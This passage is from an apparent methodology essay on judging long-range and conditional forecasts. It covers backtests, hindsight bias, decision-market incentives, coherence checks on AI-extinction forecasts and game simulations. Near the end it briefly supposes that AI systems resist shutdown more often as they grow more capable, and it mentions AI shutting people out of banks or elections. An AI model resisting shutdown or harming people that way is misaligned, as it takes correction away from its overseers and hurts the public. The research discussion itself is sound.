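*Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner et al., 2012) proposes inferring probabilities from a forecaster's wording. Muehlhauser wanted more validation of this method before relying on it. For single forecasts, the software's most heavily weighted marker is whether the probability matches the rationale. Using inferred probabilities would also weaken this marker, because the probability and the rationale would come from the same text.

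Existing collections of old forecasts often leave out the reasoning. Kott and Perconti turned statements such as "X is possible if research on Z makes enough progress" into flat predictions that X would be available. This made grading easier but removed the conditions and doubts that a reasoning score should reflect. Researchers would have to return to the original books and reports to recover them, and even that would not help with the three science fiction writers, since Karnofsky notes that they gave little or no reasoning.

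A fair test must also allow for difficulty. Arb rated how surprising each prediction was when the writer made it. Among the predictions rated most difficult, Clarke got 14 of 24 right, Asimov 10 of 21 and Heinlein 1 of 17. Hindsight may bias these ratings, because events that happened can seem more predictable than they were.

Opposing forecasts on the same question offer a better comparison because both writers face the same difficulty. In Kott and Perconti's collection, one writer expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft by 2020, while another expected no such guns on aircraft or ground vehicles. Raters could compare the two writers' reasons.

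### Which forecasts survive

People remember some forecasts because they came true and others because they were well argued. This can distort a backtest even if every surviving forecast gets a fair grade.

Suppose 400 forecasts were made decades ago, with 100 in each combination of well or badly argued and right or wrong, so the quality of the argument made no difference to accuracy. All of them survive except 80 of the badly argued forecasts that were wrong. Among the survivors, 50% of the well-argued forecasts and 83% of the badly argued ones were right. A researcher would wrongly conclude that good reasoning makes forecasts worse. Different patterns of survival could create the opposite error.

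The best protection against selection bias is to use complete sets of forecasts, such as everything in one journal over twenty years. *The Year 2000*, which contains Kahn and Wiener's list, is a complete set, and so are the records from Tetlock's project. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* praises his team for assessing forecasts systematically instead of picking particularly good or bad ones.

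### Raters who know what happened

Anyone reading a forecast about the Soviet Union from 1985 knows that the country no longer exists. As Aiyer and colleagues found in their study of medical decisions, a good outcome raised people's ratings by 0.64 standard deviations even if they said outcomes shouldn't count. If hindsight affected ratings of old rationales equally strongly, and half of the forecasts were correct, the correlation between ratings and accuracy would be about

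0.64 / √(0.64² + 4) ≈ 0.30,

even if the quality of the reasoning had no connection with accuracy. This is larger than the 0.19 that Karvetski and colleagues found for single forecasts. A backtest with ordinary raters could therefore look like a triumph while measuring only their knowledge of history.

Researchers could disguise names, dates and places, or choose obscure subjects. They could also ask raters to guess each outcome after scoring the rationale. Hindsight probably caused the correlation if it disappears among raters who guess no better than chance. But a rater who doesn't know which country a disguised rationale describes can't check its facts.

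Current language models have the same problem on a larger scale. Their training data includes histories of the twentieth century and probably articles about which of Asimov's predictions came true, and telling a model to ignore this information doesn't remove it from the model.

A better option is a model trained only on text written before a cut-off date. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of such models with different cut-offs. A model with a 1999 cut-off could read a forecast made that year about 2020 without having been trained on text that reveals the outcome. It could also give its own probability, which would help researchers estimate the question's difficulty.

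Models trained only on text from before a cut-off date have less to learn from, so they may be worse at judging arguments. Later knowledge can also leak in through misdated documents, new introductions to old books or the examples that teach a model to follow instructions. Before using such a model, researchers should ask it about events after its cut-off. If it predicts them much better than people did at the time, its training data probably included information about them.

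### How many forecasts a test needs

A study has 80% power if it has an 80% chance of detecting a real correlation of a given size. With the usual 5% significance threshold, the number of independent cases it needs is about

n = (2.80 / artanh r)² + 3,

where r is the correlation and artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which is close to r when r is small.

| True correlation | Cases needed |
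|---|---|
| 0.51, as for forecasters in the tournament | About 28 forecasters |
| 0.19, as for single forecasts | About 215 forecasts |
| 0.095, half as strong | About 870 forecasts |

A test using Kott and Perconti's 81 forecasts would have only about a 40% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.19. Even with 215 forecasts, an observed correlation of zero would have a margin of error of about 0.13 either way, so a weak correlation could still exist.

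Old forecasts are rarely independent, so researchers need more of them. If each author contributes ten forecasts and the results for the same author correlate at 0.1, researchers need 1.9 times as many forecasts, or about 410. A single event can also make many people's forecasts wrong, as the collapse of the Soviet Union did.

Comparing forecasters would take only 28 people, but each would need at least ten rationales, for a total of 280 or more. This is because the figure of 0.51 comes from people with at least ten rationales each. Tetlock's 1997 group had 34 members, which would have been enough if they had all left full rationales. The result would still have depended heavily on a few countries.

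### A protocol

Researchers could run the test in six steps.

1. Choose the journals, reports and books in advance, and include every forecast that looks at least 15 years ahead and gives at least 50 words of reasoning. Publish the rules before grading anything.
2. Have one team separate each forecast from its reasoning and write a yes-or-no question with a deadline. Two people should do this independently, and the team should drop any claim that they interpret differently.
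3. Have another team find the outcomes without seeing the reasoning. This team should also record what other people predicted at the time, as a measure of difficulty.
4. Give the disguised reasoning to at least three human raters and to a language model whose training data end before the forecast date. Use the sixty markers with their published weights, because new weights could simply fit the old outcomes.
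5. Correlate the scores with accuracy within each subject and period, allowing for difficulty and for forecasts that share an author or event. Report the results separately for raters who recognised the forecast.
6. Repeat the analysis for shorter forecasts from the same sources to see how fast validity falls with time.

The last step would estimate how quickly reasoning scores become less informative about accuracy over longer horizons. Karger and colleagues had to assume a rate at which accuracy fades, and nobody has estimated one for reasoning scores. The XPT questions that have resolved so far extend only three years, which is too short to estimate it. If the correlation were still near 0.19 after 25 years, people would have a much better reason to use reasoning scores for ordinary long-range questions, such as which countries will acquire nuclear weapons by 2050.

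### Events missing from the archive

Even a successful backtest would be weak evidence that reasoning scores work for unprecedented events. In 1997 Tetlock's nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 11% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, while the other forecasters gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse with the same rationales if someone had. The actual outcome was only about 1.09 times as likely under the specialists' estimate as under the other forecasters' (0.89 to 0.82).

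Any extinction forecast we can check has the same outcome, which is that humanity survived, so the lowest probability always scores best. A backtest on these forecasts would measure only whether high-scoring rationales came with low probabilities. A reasoning score would do better on that test if it favoured 0.38% over 3%, and better still if it favoured zero over both.

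## Judging forecasts whose condition never comes about

A backtest also has to leave out every old forecast whose condition never came about, such as any forecast of what would follow a Soviet invasion of West Germany.

Tournament organisers normally cancel a conditional forecast when its condition isn't met. Scoring it anyway would be worse. Suppose a forecaster gives a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. If AGI doesn't arrive by then and humanity survives, scoring the 6% against survival would penalise the forecaster for a risk they assigned only to a world where it did arrive.

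### How cancelling changes incentives

If forecasters can't affect the antecedent, cancelling leaves them with a reason to be honest, but sometimes a weak one. Let a be the probability of the antecedent and q the forecaster's real belief about the outcome if the antecedent happens. Reporting p instead of q worsens the forecaster's expected Brier score by

a(p − q)².

A forecast that is ten percentage points off raises the expected penalty by 0.01 if the condition is certain to be met, but by only 0.0002 if the condition has a 2% chance of being met. If the condition can't be met, the forecaster can give any number without penalty.

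The incentives are worse when forecasts help to determine whether the condition comes about. The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which people bet on what would follow from each of several options. The decision maker uses the prices to pick the best option and cancels the bets on the others. Chen, Kash and colleagues show in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* how this can reward lying.

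In one example, a manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The markets give developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. The manager pays experts for improving the Brier score of the market on whichever developer is hired.

| What the expert does | Who gets the job | Expert's expected gain | Chance of finishing on time |
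|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly raises A to 70% and leaves B at 80% | B | 0 | 80% |
| Raises A to 70% and lowers B to 65% | A | 0.01 | 70% |

The lie about B costs the expert nothing, because the manager cancels B's market after hiring A.

Chen and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can guarantee that honest reporting is the single best strategy unless every option has some chance of being chosen. Suppose two experts disagree only about an option that the manager will never choose. For any given report, both expect the same payment, because the point they disagree about never affects it. So no payment rule can make each of them strictly prefer their own honest report to the other's.

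The remedy is to choose partly at random and divide each score by the probability of the option that was selected. If the manager hires A with a probability of 5%, scores in A's market count 20 times. An expert who corrects the forecast for A expects to gain

0.05 × 20 × 0.01 = 0.01.

The 5% cancels out, so the expert would expect the same gain if A's chance of getting the job were 50%. The expert therefore no longer has any reason to influence the choice.

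But the manager now has to hire the worse developer one time in 20. Reducing this to one time in 1,000 means multiplying the scores by 1,000, and the largest possible payment grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. Chen and colleagues doubt that anyone would believe a manager who promised to do this. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests asking for forecasts about a proxy, which would let the decision maker pick the option that looks best.

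A government could use some randomness in small decisions, such as which AI companies to inspect first, but it couldn't sensibly decide by lottery whether to let anyone build AGI.

Cancelling these questions also distorts the forecaster's record. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 countries a 60% chance of backing down if it faces sanctions. Governments impose sanctions on the 20 countries where they expect sanctions to work, and 12 back down. The forecaster looks perfectly calibrated. But if sanctions would have worked on only 8 of the other 80 countries, this record is a bad reason to trust the 60% forecast for any of those 80.

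Selection can make good policies look bad, too, as when governments impose mask mandates mainly in severe pandemics.

### Checking the probabilities against each other

Coherence checks also work on conditional forecasts. The chance of an outcome X can't be lower than the chance of the antecedent A times the chance of X given A, because A followed by X is one of the ways for X to happen. It follows that

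P(A) ≤ P(X) / P(X given A).

After the XPT, the organisers asked participants how likely extinction by 2100 would be if AGI, or "transformative AI", had arrived by 2070. They defined transformative AI as a world in which economic output in some year is more than 15% above its previous record. Hadshar compares the answers with the same people's earlier forecasts of extinction caused by AI, whose medians were 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for experts.

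| Condition, by 2070 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Implied cap on the condition | Experts: extinction by 2100 | Implied cap on the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 1% | 22.5% | 6% | 33% |
| Transformative AI | 1% | 22.5% | 3% | 67% |

The two questions don't match, so the superforecasters may have given AGI by 2070 more than the roughly 22% chance their answers seem to allow. The earlier question was about extinction caused by AI, while the later one didn't mention a cause. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 from all causes was 1%, the same as their figure given AGI. Using that median instead raises the cap to 100%.

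Medians can also mislead when everyone is coherent. Here are three invented forecasters who think extinction is impossible without AGI.

| Forecaster | AGI by 2070 | Extinction given AGI | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Median | 90% | 1% | 0.1% |

Each row is consistent, but the median forecasts for extinction imply at most a 10% chance of AGI, even though two of the three forecasters put that chance at 90%. The check is therefore reliable only for one person's answers to carefully matched questions.

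Staying consistent can require an individual forecaster to revise their overall estimate substantially. Suppose a superforecaster who gave the median answers is impressed by later AI progress and now puts AGI by 2070 at 80%. If they still give extinction a 1% chance given AGI, their overall probability of extinction must be at least 0.8%, more than three times their earlier 0.225%.

The check is weakest when the condition is unlikely. If someone gives extinction a 1% chance and a particular AI accident a 0.5% chance, the rule allows any probability of extinction given the accident, even 100%. Questions with unlikely conditions are also the ones that organisers most often have to cancel.

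In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) found that the forecasters they surveyed often struggled at first to give coherent conditional forecasts about AI. The survey software flagged contradictions and prompted them to revise their answers. In a later exercise, seven superforecasters gave probabilities for 16 combinations of events and saw what these implied about extinction. Two had raised their overall estimates of extinction since the main survey, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether these two changed their minds because they worked through the combinations or because of several months of news.

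### Finding earlier events that matter

Instead of waiting for AGI, forecasters can look for cruxes that will resolve within a few years. A conditional tree arranges these in a sequence, with separate forecasts depending on how each turns out. To compare possible events, Karger and colleagues propose the Evidence Ratio:

|mean P(X given A) − mean P(X given not A)| / (ε + average standard deviation).

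The numerator measures how much the event A would change the average forecast of X. The average standard deviation measures how much forecasters would still disagree once they knew whether A had happened. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

One of their illustrative trees starts with whether AI will score above 70% on APPS, a set of programming problems, by 2030. If it does, the chance of annual world economic growth above 15% by 2045 is 45%, and otherwise it is 10%. They don't give individual forecasts, so suppose three people answer 35%, 45% and 55% for the first case and 5%, 10% and 15% for the second. The standard deviations are 10 and 5 percentage points, so the ratio is

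35 / 7.5 ≈ 4.7.

A second tree starts with whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series. The chance of rapid growth is 15% either way, so the ratio is zero.

A high ratio shows that forecasters think an event matters and agree about how much, but they could all be wrong. The ratio can also be low for an event that everyone considers important. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction at 1% if an event happens and 0.1% if it doesn't, while a concerned expert says 40% and 20%. Both think the event at least doubles the risk, but they disagree so much about its size that the ratio is only about 0.5.

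The formula also leaves out the probability of the event. Karger and colleagues point out that a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of nuclear extinction but is extremely unlikely. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are much more likely but would barely change that risk. They want forecasters to look for events between these extremes.

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and turned the warning signs the interviewees suggested into 75 questions. They then asked eight sceptical superforecasters to estimate how much the answers would change their forecasts of extinction caused by AI. Their measure of a question's value takes probability into account. It is the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that the forecaster expects the answer to remove.

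Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular ones on forecasting sites (p = 0.025). But even the best questions removed little uncertainty. The top one for 2030, about AI systems shutting many people out of things like bank accounts, elections or housing, removed an average of 3.55%. Most of this came from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which gave the question a value of 25%. For the other seven, the question's value averaged about 0.5%.

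Experts and superforecasters sometimes read the same event in opposite ways. One question was whether 2070 would arrive without any AGI that had passed tests of both ability and alignment. If that happened, experts would on average multiply their estimate of the risk by 1.5, while superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that superforecasters may have taken the absence of a safe AGI to mean there was probably no AGI at all.

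When the first questions resolve in 2030, researchers can ask participants for new forecasts and see whether they changed their minds as they had predicted. This would test whether people know what would persuade them, but not whether their new forecasts of extinction are right. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how accurate conditional forecasts are.

### Standards for counterfactual arguments

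Historians have long argued about conditions that never came about. In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging these arguments. The table applies them to the claim that a ban on training larger AI models would halve the risk of extinction.

| Criterion | What a reader could ask |
|---|---|
| Clarity | What exactly would the ban cover, and when would it start? |
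| Assumptions that fit together | Would governments that distrust each other enough to race also help each other enforce a ban? |
| Few changes to known history | How much else would have to be different for governments to agree? |
| Consistency with theory | Does the argument fit what economists know about how companies respond to restrictions? |
| Consistency with statistics | How often have international bans on a technology held? |
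| Further predictions | What else should be true today if the reasoning is right? |

The assumptions behind a counterfactual have to be consistent with each other. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the United States would have grown almost as fast in the nineteenth century without railways, partly because people might have developed motor vehicles sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a society able to build motor vehicles that early would also have been able to build railways.

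The last criterion is the most useful for a forecast that nobody can score, because it leads to claims that people can check. If limits on computing power would slow AI down, companies with less computing power should already be making slower progress. Finding that they aren't would weaken the case that the ban would slow AI down, even if no government ever adopts it.

Some of the criteria work poorly for arguments about AI. Any argument about AGI requires a large departure from known history, so marking it down for this would penalise the subject rather than the reasoning. The criteria also come without evidence that arguments meeting them are more accurate. They are standards for a debate, and raters could apply them more strictly to conclusions they dislike.

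Forecasters also use counterfactuals to excuse their mistakes. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes two common defences, that the predicted event almost happened and that it will happen eventually. The first easily meets the criterion about history, since it changes very little of what actually happened. Judges who accept it should ask how many of the forecaster's successes came equally close to being failures.

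### Worlds that can run more than once

Researchers can restart a simulation and change one thing. Karger and colleagues say IARPA's FOCUS programme, which relied on simulations, cost tens of millions of dollars from 2018 to 2021. IARPA says the programme improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but its public summary gives no accuracy figures.

*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (2021), an IARPA-funded study of small teams making counterfactual forecasts, found that team forecasts improved when researchers included members' initial estimates as well as their final ones. Members had already done most of their analysis before giving their initial estimates.

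A newer project, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), is described in more detail. It uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight wars. Forecasters read a report on the game at turn 60 and predict what will happen up to 210 turns later. For conditional questions, the researchers copy the saved game, make one change, such as turning a civilisation into a republic or giving it 500 gold, and let the copy continue. They can then score forecasts for both versions of the game.

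Lee and colleagues tried this with nine language models. Every model's forecasts for the altered games were better, on average, when it was told about the change. But in a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score was 0.169 without a condition, 0.165 with a meaningless one and 0.360 with the switch to a republic. They take this as a sign that the model was responding to the change itself and not just to the word "if". A score of 0.360 is also worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%, so the model may have recognized that the change mattered without being able to predict its effects.

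It is unclear how much skill at forecasting in a game reflects skill at forecasting in the real world. Across 30 models, the rank correlation between scores on ordinary forecasts in the game and scores on real-world questions was 0.63 for game questions that looked 30 turns ahead, 0.17 at 150 turns and 0.48 at 210 turns. Ten human participants answered 24 questions, and their average forecast was no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. The game also has fixed rules and computer opponents that follow them, whereas a real government can change its policies.

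Lee and colleagues scored forecasts, not rationales, but their method could help test reasoning scores. Researchers could ask people to explain their conditional forecasts, score the explanations, and then run the ordinary and altered versions of the game. If the scores predicted accuracy equally well in both, researchers would have more reason to trust them for conditions that never come about in real life.

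### Scoring the model behind the forecast

Climate scientists have scored some conditional forecasts whose exact conditions never came about. A climate model projects how much the world will warm if emissions follow a certain path, but actual emissions always differ from that path at least slightly. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and colleagues examined 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. They compared projected with observed warming, first directly and then per unit of extra heat that greenhouse gases and other influences trapped.

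Suppose an old model projected 1.0°C of warming from an extra 2 watts of trapped heat per square metre, but trapped heat rose by only 1.2 watts and the temperature by 0.6°C. The projection was 0.4°C too high because its emissions assumptions were wrong, but the model's estimate of 0.5°C of warming per extra watt was correct.

Ten of the 17 projections matched the observed warming, and 14 did after this adjustment. One of the best-known projections, which James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988, overestimated warming by about 50%. Most of the error came from overestimating future levels of methane and of the industrial gases that governments later agreed to restrict.

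The method works because a climate model gives a relationship between heat and temperature, not a single answer for one set of conditions. Some forecasts about AI have the same form. If a forecaster explains how test scores should rise with computing power, readers can check the explanation even if companies use half as much computing power as the forecaster assumed. A statement that extinction has a 6% chance given AGI doesn't tell readers how to adjust the forecast for different conditions. Raters could therefore give credit to rationales that explain how a forecast should change if conditions turn out differently.

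The adjustment also needs an observed result. Global temperature changes every year, so measurements will eventually show whether a model of it is wrong. Extinction has no such intermediate measurements, so readers can test only the earlier parts of a model, such as the claim that AI systems resist shutdown more often as they become more capable.

### Choosing between 1% and 6% if AGI never arrives

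Suppose AGI hasn't arrived by 2070, and the organisers cancel both the superforecasters' forecast of 1% and the experts' forecast of 6%. Coherence checks could have exposed careless forecasters decades earlier, but either figure can belong to a coherent set of probabilities. Judges could compare the arguments using Tetlock and Belkin's criteria, though the judges' own views about AI might affect the result.

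A simulation would help only if people trusted it. To build one, programmers would have to decide how advanced AI behaves and how well governments respond, which is largely what the two sides disagree about. The simulation would show what follows from those assumptions, but not whether they are right.

The best evidence would probably come from conditional trees and from testing parts of each side's model. By 2070, people would know which warning signs had appeared, and whether AI systems had become harder or easier to control as their abilities grew. This could show that one side had understood the early steps better, but people still wouldn't know how likely an AGI would have been to kill everyone.
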